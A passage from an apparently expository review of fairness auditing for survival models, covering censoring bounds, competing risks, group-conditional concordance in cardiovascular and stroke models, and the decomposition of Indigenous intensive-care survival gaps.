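All three methods fail if leaving the study is related to risk in a way that the recorded features don't capture. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review that found dropout in nearly all cancer studies, with rates as high as 53% for colorectal cancer. Patients with advanced disease may leave because it is progressing quickly, while others leave because of side effects. If these reasons are more common in one group, the error differs between groups and distorts SPD(t).

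No test on the dataset can determine whether leaving the study was related to dying, because different relationships between the two can produce exactly the same records. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) explains this result, which dates from 1975.

Knowing why records were censored can still help. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* treats censoring as harmless when a data source stops for everybody, but warns of bias when patients drop out of an insurance database because their health has changed. An auditor could tell these cases apart if the dataset had a column for the reason.

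Without assumptions about the people who left, an auditor can still calculate worst-case limits. Status at time t is unknown only for people censored before t, so

events ÷ n ≤ risk by time t ≤ (events + early losses) ÷ n.

If 200 of 1,000 people have the event and another 300 leave early, the risk is between 20% and 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate lies between 20% and 29%, depending on when people leave. It reaches 29% if all 300 leave before the first event, since 200 ÷ 700 = 0.29.

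Now compare this group with an advantaged one in which 250 of 1,000 people have the event and 50 leave early.

| | Risk, lowest to highest | Survival, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% |
| Advantaged group | 25% to 30% | 70% to 75% |

SPD(t) could be anything from 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 to 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10. The width of this range, 0.35, is the fraction of one group lost early plus the fraction of the other lost early. A sample ten times as large with the same loss rates would give a range just as wide.

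Medical knowledge can narrow such ranges by setting a maximum for average survival after dropout. Wang and colleagues suggest three months for some lung cancer trials, where patients typically live no more than two to five months after leaving. If 43% of patients drop out, the upper limit for average survival is 0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.3 months above the lower limit.

When few people drop out of a study, a rough check may be enough. *Cervical Cancer Survival in Mali* reports that 6.4% of the patients in a hospital cohort were lost to follow-up. Assuming that they all died at their last contact lowered the median survival only from 15.5 to 14.1 months. But a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group, so a fairness audit has to repeat the check for each group.

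### Counting people, events and person-time

A group's share of a survival dataset can mean its share of people, observed events, or person-time. People are the usual unit. Observed events matter because a model learns who is at risk mainly from people who had the event. Person-time is the sum of everyone's follow-up, so ten people each observed for two years contribute 20 person-years in total.

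| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Representation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Observed events | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Person-years | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |

The three rates differ because the disadvantaged group has four times the event rate (0.20 a year against 0.05) and half the average follow-up (two years against four).

If the hazard is constant, the relative standard error of its estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √events, or 7% in both groups. The dataset is therefore equally informative about the two yearly rates, even though one group has half as many people. It is much less informative about the disadvantaged group's survival after five years, because few of its members stayed in the study that long. A perfect representation rate for events is not necessarily good, since it can mean that the smaller group is dying faster.

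Do and colleagues' version of the Framingham heart data has 2,650 women and 2,049 men, a representation rate of 0.77. Their censoring percentages imply about 649 deaths among the women and 824 among the men, a rate of 0.79. The two rates are nearly identical, but the smaller group is men by headcount and women by deaths.

Do and colleagues also shortened follow-up without changing the number of participants. FLChain, a study of mortality among residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or more, followed both sexes for up to 15 years. The researchers cut the men's maximum follow-up in the training and validation data to 13, 11, 9 and then 7 years. They did the same with Framingham, going from 35 years down to 15.

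As the men's follow-up got shorter, the difference between the sexes' Brier scores (the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities) grew. The models still ranked people by risk about as well, but their probabilities became less accurate. In FLChain, the representation rate by headcount was about 0.81 throughout, so a check on the number of people would not have detected the shorter follow-up that caused the difference.

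Shorter follow-up for some groups is also common outside experiments. According to Do and colleagues, minorities and people with public insurance have fewer records, shorter follow-up and fewer laboratory tests at most academic hospitals. Differences in censoring between hospitals add to the problem when the hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) examines this case.

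### Unequal follow-up in cancer data

The National Wilms Tumor Study follows people who had a childhood kidney cancer. *Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study* gives the share who were lost within ten years of enrolment:

- non-Hispanic white participants, 9.5%
- Asian participants, 19.5%
- African American participants, 22.4%
- Hispanic participants, 25.9%.

Among participants born outside the United States, 35.5% were lost to follow-up, compared with 12.2% of those born there. With losses of this size, the worst-case range for the ten-year survival gap between Hispanic and white participants would be about 35 percentage points wide.

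The researchers searched the National Death Index for missing deaths. They expected about 79 deaths among the 2,351 people and found 18. They found half of the expected deaths among people with a Social Security number on file, compared with 18% among people without one. Some of the shortfall could be because fewer people had died than expected, but the difference between the two groups suggests that linking records works least well for people who are hardest to identify.

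Treating lost patients as censored can make survival look too good. In a simulation of small cancer registries, *Impact of the Management and Proportion of Lost to Follow-Up Cases* found that this overestimated survival most for cancers with a poor prognosis. Excluding the lost patients avoided the bias in the simulation, but exclusion reduces the representation of groups that lose a larger share of their patients. If a file has 1,000 white and 200 Hispanic patients, exclusion at the Wilms study's loss rates leaves 905 and 148, and the representation rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

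SEER, the National Cancer Institute's registry programme, is the best-known American source of cancer survival data. Rahman and Purushotham (2022), in *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*, used its records to test how unequal censoring affects predictions. They created the unequal censoring artificially, so the experiment shows its effect on a model but does not measure how well SEER follows patients of each race.

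The researchers began with 500 breast cancer patients from each of four groups, White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, all with an observed event. A neural network trained on these records predicted similar survival curves for every group. They then changed the event indicator from 1 to 0 for 250 White patients and shortened their follow-up by random amounts, as if the study had lost contact with them. The predicted curve for White patients rose above the others. When they censored patients in the other groups instead, those groups' curves rose.

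This censoring is related to risk, because patients who would have died early also leave early. The data include the time those patients survived but not their deaths, so the model predicts a lower risk for the group. Changing the White patients' records left the groups equal in size, so the representation rate was still 1, but White patients now had half as many observed events as each of the other groups.

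Rahman and Purushotham measure unfairness at a given time as the largest distance between any group's average predicted survival and the average for everyone. For race, the results were:

| Model | No censoring | White patients censored | Other patients censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model with a fairness penalty | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| Neural Cox model with a fairness penalty | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
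| Fair DeepPseudo, their own model | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Fair DeepPseudo with censoring weights | – | 0.020 | 0.065 |

A Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. The disparity roughly tripled for both Cox models, although the patients' actual survival had not changed. Weighting for censoring reduced the disparity. The starting sample included only patients with an observed event, so its similar curves are not evidence that breast cancer patients of different races survive equally long.

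Some evidence also suggests that SEER misses few deaths overall. *Detection of missed deaths in cancer registry data to reduce bias* describes a method that looks for implausibly good long-term survival. The method flagged 696 missed deaths in SEER, or 0.02% of the patients who had died, compared with 0.9% in German registry data. In the German data, it grouped patients by diagnosis, sex, age and stage. Such grouping could easily overlook missed deaths concentrated in one ethnic group.

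### Parity between predicted survival curves

A survival model predicts a complete curve for every person, including those whose real outcome is censored. SPD on predictions therefore has no missing values. Do and colleagues define demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, as statistical independence between the predicted survival time and the protected attribute. The groups' average predicted curves must then be equal at every time:

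Ŝ(t | disadvantaged) = Ŝ(t | advantaged) for all t ≥ 0.

Requiring predicted survival time to be independent of group is stricter than requiring parity at five years, which two quite different survival curves can satisfy if they cross at that point. To approach independence, the method adds a penalty to the model's training. The penalty estimates mutual information, which measures how much a person's predicted survival time reveals about the person's group. Mutual information is zero only when the two are independent.

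They increased the penalty as long as the overall Brier score on validation data did not worsen by more than 5%. The table shows the average changes on test data for one model type, a neural Cox model. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed event rates.

| Dataset and attribute | Largest gap between group curves | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
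| FLChain, sex | −71% | +1.2% | +29% |
| Framingham, sex | −4% | −0.2% | −3% |
| SUPPORT, race | −23% | +1.0% | +1.4% |

The method nearly equalised the curves in FLChain but made calibration somewhat worse, and with another network the calibration error more than doubled. It changed little in Framingham, where the penalty moved the predictions towards the middle of the two observed curves. Full parity there would make the predictions wrong for both men and women.

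Do and colleagues acknowledge that parity requires true survival to be independent of group, which is false for diseases that affect the sexes differently. They also assume independent censoring and leave the effect of risk-related censoring on disparities to future work. Predicted survival curves can therefore be equal across groups when the true curves differ, and the difference may not be visible in the training data.

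Another weakness of Rahman and Purushotham's measure is that it depends on group sizes. If two equally large groups have average predicted survival of 80% and 70%, each is five points from the overall average of 75%, and the measure is 0.05. If the second group makes up only a tenth of the data, the overall average is 79%, and the measure rises to 0.09 even though the gap between the groups is still ten points.

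In one of their results, parity also improved while predictions got worse. On the full SEER data, where 75% of the records are censored, adding censoring weights to their model improved its parity score for race from 0.065 to 0.033. But its Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.474, which is worse than the roughly 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. The model still ranked patients fairly well, so an auditor who checked only parity and ranking would not have noticed that its probabilities were badly wrong.

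### Comparing prediction errors instead

Another measure, concordance imparity, proposed by Zhang and Weiss, compares how accurate a model's predictions are for each group. It uses pairs of people in which the shorter time ended in an observed event, so it is clear who had the event first. For each group, it calculates how often the model gives that person the higher risk, then takes the largest difference between groups.

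On a censored version of COMPAS, an ordinary random survival forest ordered 55% of the pairs correctly for Black defendants and 80% for the others, an imparity of 25 points. A forest that used the measure when building its trees ordered 69% and 79% correctly, an imparity of 10 points.

Zhang and Weiss also test whether predicted probabilities match Kaplan–Meier estimates within each group. A model passes if no group shows a statistically significant mismatch, so passing is easier when groups are small. One of their datasets has only 432 people, and the test splits each group into ten parts.

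Sonabend and colleagues tested whether existing accuracy measures can detect bias. In 29 survival datasets, they damaged the disadvantaged group's records by either shuffling the features of some members or removing members. They raised the affected share from 0 to 90%, trained a random survival forest each time and recorded the gap between groups on eight measures.

Shuffling features reliably widened the gap on five measures, and removing people reliably widened it on seven. Removing 90% of the group added about 0.075 to the gap in the standard concordance index, which runs from 0.5 for random ordering to 1 for perfect ordering. The experiment did not make censoring unequal or introduce errors into the recorded outcomes, so it does not show whether the measures would detect either problem.

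| | SPD(t) or difference in restricted means | Concordance imparity | Gaps in the measures tested by Sonabend and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | time to the event | ranking of people by risk | ranking, calibration or overall error |
| Can check a dataset without a model | yes | no | no |
| Zero for a perfect model when one group has twice the risk | no | yes | yes for ranking, not always for overall error |

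These measures therefore complement SPD(t) but cannot replace it. Censoring can also affect them, because pairs in which one person is lost early drop out of the ranking comparison. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) adjusts for this with censoring weights, but these too depend on assumptions about who leaves.

Komiyama and Matsuda calculate how much the Brier score can vary without such assumptions. If a model predicts a 90% chance of survival for someone lost before time t, the squared error is 0.01 if the person is alive at t and 0.81 if not, a difference of 0.80. If 30% of a group are lost and all of them have that prediction, the group's score can vary by 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. The gap between men and women in Do and colleagues' ordinary Framingham model was only 0.04.

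In three applications, Komiyama and Matsuda tested whether one prediction model was better than another under every possible pattern of censoring. The usual ranking held only for mortgage data with little censoring. Comparing two groups is even harder because the groups contain different people, so the uncertainty about each group's event times adds up. When two models are tested on the same people, part of the uncertainty cancels because the unknown event times are the same for both.

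## Survival models for heart disease and intensive care

Predictions can be unfair even when follow-up is complete. Three recent studies of heart disease, stroke and intensive care found differences between groups that would not be visible in the groups' sizes or in the gap between their survival curves.

### Deaths from other causes

A competing risk is an event that makes the event of interest impossible. Someone who dies of cancer during a heart study can no longer have a heart attack, whereas a censored person still could. A layoff is likewise a competing risk for resignation, and early repayment is a competing risk for loan default.

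Researchers often treat competing events as censoring. Jeanselme cites an analysis of 100 publications in which nearly half used the Kaplan–Meier method despite competing risks. A third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%.

Suppose a study follows two groups of 100 people for two years. All deaths from causes other than heart attacks happen in the first year, and all heart attacks happen in the second.

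| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from other causes, year 1 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Heart attacks, year 2 | 12 of 60 | 18 of 90 |
| True two-year risk of a heart attack | 12% | 18% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate with other deaths censored | 20% | 20% |

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who died from other causes would have had heart attacks at the same rate as the survivors. It therefore overstates the risk of a heart attack by eight percentage points in one group and two in the other. The representation rate is 1 and SPD(t) for heart attacks is zero, although one group has four times as many deaths from other causes.

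Jeanselme proves a general formula for the error:

(estimate with competing events censored − true risk) ÷ estimate = probability that a competing event comes first,

where the probability is for people who would otherwise have had the event of interest by time t. In the example it is 8 ÷ 20 = 40% for the disadvantaged group and 2 ÷ 20 = 10% for the advantaged one. Jeanselme suggests correcting existing risk scores by multiplying them by the probability that no competing event comes first, which here gives 20% × 0.6 = 12%, but did not test this.

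The 20% is the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else, provided that deaths from other causes are unrelated to heart risk. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for the next ten years needs the risk in the real world.

More flexible models do not solve the problem. In 25 simulated datasets of 30,000 people each, three types of neural network and a standard regression model all overestimated risk by about as much as the formula predicts when they treated competing events as censoring.

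### Overestimated risk in the Framingham data

Jeanselme then used records of 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, who were followed for more than 20 years. The event of interest was cardiovascular disease. Nobody was censored before the end of the study, so the recorded shares are complete.

| Group | People | Cardiovascular disease | Died of another cause first | Estimated risk if those deaths count as censored |
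|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 2,393 | 17.7% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| 50 or older | 2,041 | 36.0% | 25.6% | 42.8% |
| Women | 2,490 | 18.9% | 16.8% | 20.9% |
| Men | 1,944 | 35.3% | 18.9% | 39.9% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures rather than taken from the study, and it assumes that the ratio between the two hazards stays constant in each group. In the older group, 38.4% had neither event and 58.4% of the events were cardiovascular, so the estimate is 1 − 0.384^0.584 = 42.8%. Censoring the other deaths would add about seven percentage points to the older group's estimated risk and about one to the younger group's.

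This cannot be seen from the representation rate, which is 0.85 by age and 0.78 by sex. At the end of the study, SPD(t) for remaining free of cardiovascular disease is −0.18 between older and younger people. An auditor who censored the other deaths would get −0.24 and could not tell from that number that nearly a quarter of the gap was an error. These values are also inferred from the table.

The study's own evidence from prediction models is weaker. Jeanselme compared a neural network that accounts for other deaths with a version that censors them. Accounting for them improved the older group's Brier score by 0.022 at one year, 0.004 at five years and 0.001 at ten, with standard deviations of 0.011, 0.004 and 0.003. In theory, the improvement should grow over time as other deaths accumulate; cardiovascular disease made up 94% of the recorded events at one year but only 69% at ten. Another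 type of network had a slightly worse one-year score when it accounted for other deaths, so the large early improvement may be due more to chance differences in training than to accounting for other deaths.

The choice of model also affected treatment. Recent US guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 whose ten-year risk is at least 10%. Under that rule, accounting for other deaths spared 1.8% of people unnecessary treatment, but the share left untreated despite being at risk rose by 0.2%. The censoring model's extra overtreatment was 3.5 times as large for men as for women.

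Jeanselme attributes the difference between the sexes to competing risks, but men died from other causes only slightly more often than women, and that gap was not significant. A more likely reason is that men had nearly twice the rate of cardiovascular disease, which could put more of them near the 10% cut-off. The ratio is also imprecise, since 1.8% of this dataset is at most 80 people.

### Ranking people across groups

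Hospitals often use risk scores to decide who gets help first, so the order of the scores can matter more than their exact values. A model ranks two people correctly if it gives the higher risk to the one who has the event first. The concordance index is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

*Towards Fair Predictions* divides this index by group. For groups a and b, the group-conditional concordance index is

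xCI(a, b) = P(the model gives person i a higher risk than person j | i has the event first, i is in a, j is in b).

If a and b are the same group, xCI(a, b) is the ordinary index within that group. If they differ, it measures ranking across the two groups, and their order matters. For Black and white patients, xCI(Black, white) covers the pairs in which the Black patient had the event first, and xCI(white, Black) covers those in which the white patient did.

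The overall index is an average of these values, each weighted by its number of pairs. A model can therefore score well overall while failing in a direction with few pairs. Suppose the hazard is four times as high in group A as in group B and nothing else distinguishes people's risks. The person from A then has the event first in 80% of cross-group pairs. A model that always gives the person from A the higher risk is right in all of those pairs and wrong in the other 20%, where the person from B has the event first.

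This example also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that a cross-group gap does not prove that a model is wrong about either group. The model's ranking uses everything there is to know about each person's risk, yet the gap between the two directions is as large as possible. Raising every score in one group by the same amount improves one direction, worsens the other and leaves the within-group values unchanged, so closing the gap this way can make the predicted risks less accurate.

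To correct for the pairs that censoring hides, the researchers give each usable pair a weight of

1 ÷ (K_a(t) × K_b(t)),

where K is the share of a group still uncensored at the time t of the earlier event. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other remain, the pair counts 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 times. The calculation stops at a chosen time, before too few people are left. It also assumes that, within each group, leaving the study is unrelated to both the event time and the risk score.

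An experiment with FLChain, the Minnesota mortality study, shows what the cross-group values can detect. The researchers trained one Cox model with sex as an input and one without. They then created a proxy for sex by raising one of every woman's blood measurements and lowering another.

| Model | Man died first | Woman died first |
|---|---|---|
| With sex | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| Without sex | 0.641 | 0.628 |
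| Without sex, altered blood measurements | 0.775 | 0.465 |

Removing sex almost eliminated the gap, and the proxy restored most of it. The indices within each sex stayed at about 0.60 for men and 0.67 for women, so comparing accuracy within each sex would not have shown either change.

### Stroke and heart disease predictions

The researchers applied the index to two sets of real predictions. The first set estimates ten-year stroke risk, using combined data on Black and white participants from three American cohorts: Framingham Offspring, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC). The second comes from PREVENT, the American Heart Association's risk equations, applied to about 20,000 patients in Truveta, a database of US health records. PREVENT has separate equations for men and women and does not use race.

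In the table, group A is Black participants for the stroke models and men for PREVENT. Group B is white participants or women.

| Model | Within A | Within B | A had the event first | B had the event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, Cox model | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Stroke, random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Stroke, accelerated failure time model | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |
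| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| PREVENT, atherosclerotic disease | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| PREVENT, heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

The stroke models were almost equally accurate within each race. In pairs of one Black and one white participant, the Cox model ranked the two correctly by risk 84% of the time when the Black participant had the stroke first, but only 62% of the time when the white participant did. If a clinic used the model to fill a few places in a prevention programme, it would more often pass over high-risk white patients in favour of Black patients at lower risk.

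Part of this gap is probably real, because strokes are much more common among Black adults. The study doesn't separate that part from model errors, and it reports neither group counts nor confidence intervals for these results.

The representation rate can only be guessed from related work. *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race* (Hong, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) compared stroke models in the same three cohorts plus a fourth, REGARDS. Healio (2023) reports that the pool had 62,482 participants, 29% of them Black. If the rest were white, the pool's rate was 0.29 ÷ 0.71 = 0.41, but the rate without REGARDS could be quite different. SPD(t) at ten years would presumably show that a smaller share of Black participants than white participants remained free of stroke. Neither measure would show that the models' mistakes across races were mostly in one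 direction.

Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction*, trained stroke models on the same three cohorts with a penalty for differences between the races' predictions, to push them towards parity. The penalty improved ranking across races but made the predicted probabilities less accurate within each race. Models that left out race fell between the two extremes.

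PREVENT's ranking accuracy, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the sex of the person whose event came later. For atherosclerotic disease, it was about 0.80 when that person was a woman and 0.70 when that person was a man, regardless of the sex of the person whose event came first. One explanation is that women who stay well tend to have low scores, which makes them easy to rank below someone who falls ill. The researchers concluded that PREVENT had no substantial disparity in ranking between the sexes.

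Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found wider gaps between other groups in a larger analysis, *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, which used records of 554,675 Truveta patients. Most subgroups had similar results, but the index was 0.849 for white patients and 0.679 for Asian patients, 0.645 for people with a college education and 0.935 for those without, and 0.578 for people with private insurance and 0.859 for those with public insurance. The researchers still call PREVENT fair across demographic and social groups. That is hard to accept for education and insurance, where the gaps are wider than in any of the stroke models.

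These groups would probably have passed a fixed-time parity check. Only 1.8% of the patients had an event within ten years, so SPD(t) between two groups of equal size could not exceed 3.6 percentage points, even if one group had no events. The representation rate would depend on how many patients of each kind Truveta has records for and would be the same for any model.

SPD on predictions is more informative here because it changes when a model raises or lowers a whole group's scores. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* reports an SPD of −0.331 between women and men aged 65 to 74 for CHARGE-AF, an atrial fibrillation risk score that does not include sex as an input. The equal opportunity difference was −0.311, so the lower scores also made the model miss a larger share of the women who developed the condition than of the men who did.

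### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

A survival gap can also be the sum of several larger gaps that mostly cancel. Plečko developed a method that separates them and applied it to Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients in Australian intensive care units. It divides the gap into three parts:

- The direct part is the difference that remains between patients with the same demographics and clinical condition.
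- The indirect part comes from differences in clinical condition, such as more severe illness on arrival.
- The spurious part comes from characteristics that are associated with group membership but that the method assumes it does not cause. Here these are age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode.

"Spurious" is a technical term and doesn't mean that the difference in survival is unreal.

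The calculation starts from a model of survival at time t, given a patient's group x, demographics z and clinical condition w. It then averages the predictions over a chosen mix of patients:

average survival = Σ S(t | x, z, w) × P(w | x′, z) × P(z | x″).

Setting x, x′ and x″ all to "Indigenous" gives the survival of Indigenous patients. Changing them to "non-Indigenous" one at a time, in that order, changes survival first by the direct part, then by the indirect part, and then by the spurious part. The final result is the survival of non-Indigenous patients, so the parts add up exactly to the total gap. Repeating this for each t shows how the parts change over time.

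An earlier study, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), gives exact figures for a simpler outcome, survival until discharge from hospital. It covers 1,035,890 Australian intensive care patients, 3.7% of them Indigenous, and 38,844 Black and white patients at a Boston hospital. The table gives the minority group's survival rate minus the majority group's, in percentage points.

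| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Indigenous and non-Indigenous | +0.5 | −2.7 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Boston, Black and white | +1.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

The totals have opposite signs in the two countries, but each part has the same sign in both. Minority patients arrived in worse health, which lowered their survival. They were also younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which raised their survival. A hospital that looked only at Australia's total of −0.4 could easily miss the much larger disadvantage from poor health.

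### Survival after intensive care

The 2026 study followed 249,958 patients from 181 Australian hospitals, admitted between January 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 10,436 were Indigenous. Plečko used death records to track survival for 180 days after admission.

During the first three weeks, Indigenous patients' survival fell further and further behind. The gap then shrank, and by day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients. From day 80, the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

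The indirect part reached almost three percentage points against Indigenous patients after 50 days and kept growing until day 180, in a cohort where fewer than 10% of patients died. The spurious and direct parts both favoured Indigenous patients. The spurious part also kept growing, but the direct part levelled off after about 50 days.

SPD(t) is the total gap that Plečko reports, so checking it would have found a disadvantage at three weeks but approximate parity at 90 or 180 days. Lack of data is not the main reason for the later result, because with 10,436 Indigenous patients and about 90% survival, the margin of error should be roughly 0.6 percentage points, far less than the indirect part of the gap.

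The representation rate is 10,436 ÷ 239,522 = 0.04, which mostly reflects how small the Indigenous population is. Comparing the group's share of patients with its share of the population could also mislead. Plečko and colleagues calculated that Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter it for emergency surgery. Because the Indigenous population is relatively young, and young people rarely need intensive care, its share of patients could look proportionate despite these higher risks. This last point is an inference that neither study makes.

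The higher admission rates may also explain the direct part, which should not be read as evidence that hospitals treat Indigenous patients better. Plečko and colleagues suggest that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. These patients are more likely to survive than the severe cases that make up more of the majority group, so belonging to the minority looks protective. The apparent advantage appeared in medical admissions in both countries, as this explanation would predict.

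Plečko also examined readmission to intensive care, for which death is a competing risk. The analysis estimates readmission in a hypothetical world without deaths. To allow for a link between the two events, it repeats the calculation with weak, moderate and strong correlations between the time to death and the time to readmission. Indigenous patients had a higher burden of readmission, and the gap grew over time. Their worse health contributed to the gap, while their younger age reduced it. The direct part of the gap also pointed to more readmissions, but its confidence intervals were too wide for a firm conclusion.

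### What the method assumes about causes

The total gap can be estimated without a theory of what causes what, but the three parts cannot. The method assumes that:

- no unmeasured factor affects both a patient's group and clinical condition, or either of these and survival, beyond what the demographic variables capture
- group membership does not cause the demographic characteristics
- censoring is unrelated to survival among patients with the same recorded features.

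The last assumption is plausible for deaths in this study, because censoring happened mainly when the researchers extracted the data. The others are more doubtful. Plečko acknowledges that living in a remote area could affect both patients' condition on arrival and their survival after discharge, and that genetic differences could also interfere. The method cannot yet test how much such factors would change the results.

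The study treats socioeconomic status as a background characteristic that Indigenous status does not cause. But if discrimination has made Indigenous people poorer, the effect of poverty on survival belongs in the indirect part of the disparity. Moving it there would increase the indirect disadvantage without changing the total disparity, since Plečko and colleagues found that lower socioeconomic status raised the risk of death.

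Age raises a similar problem. Indigenous patients' younger age counts in their favour in the spurious part, because younger patients survive more often. But if people enter intensive care younger because they became seriously ill earlier in life, their age is partly a result of the disadvantage the study is meant to measure.
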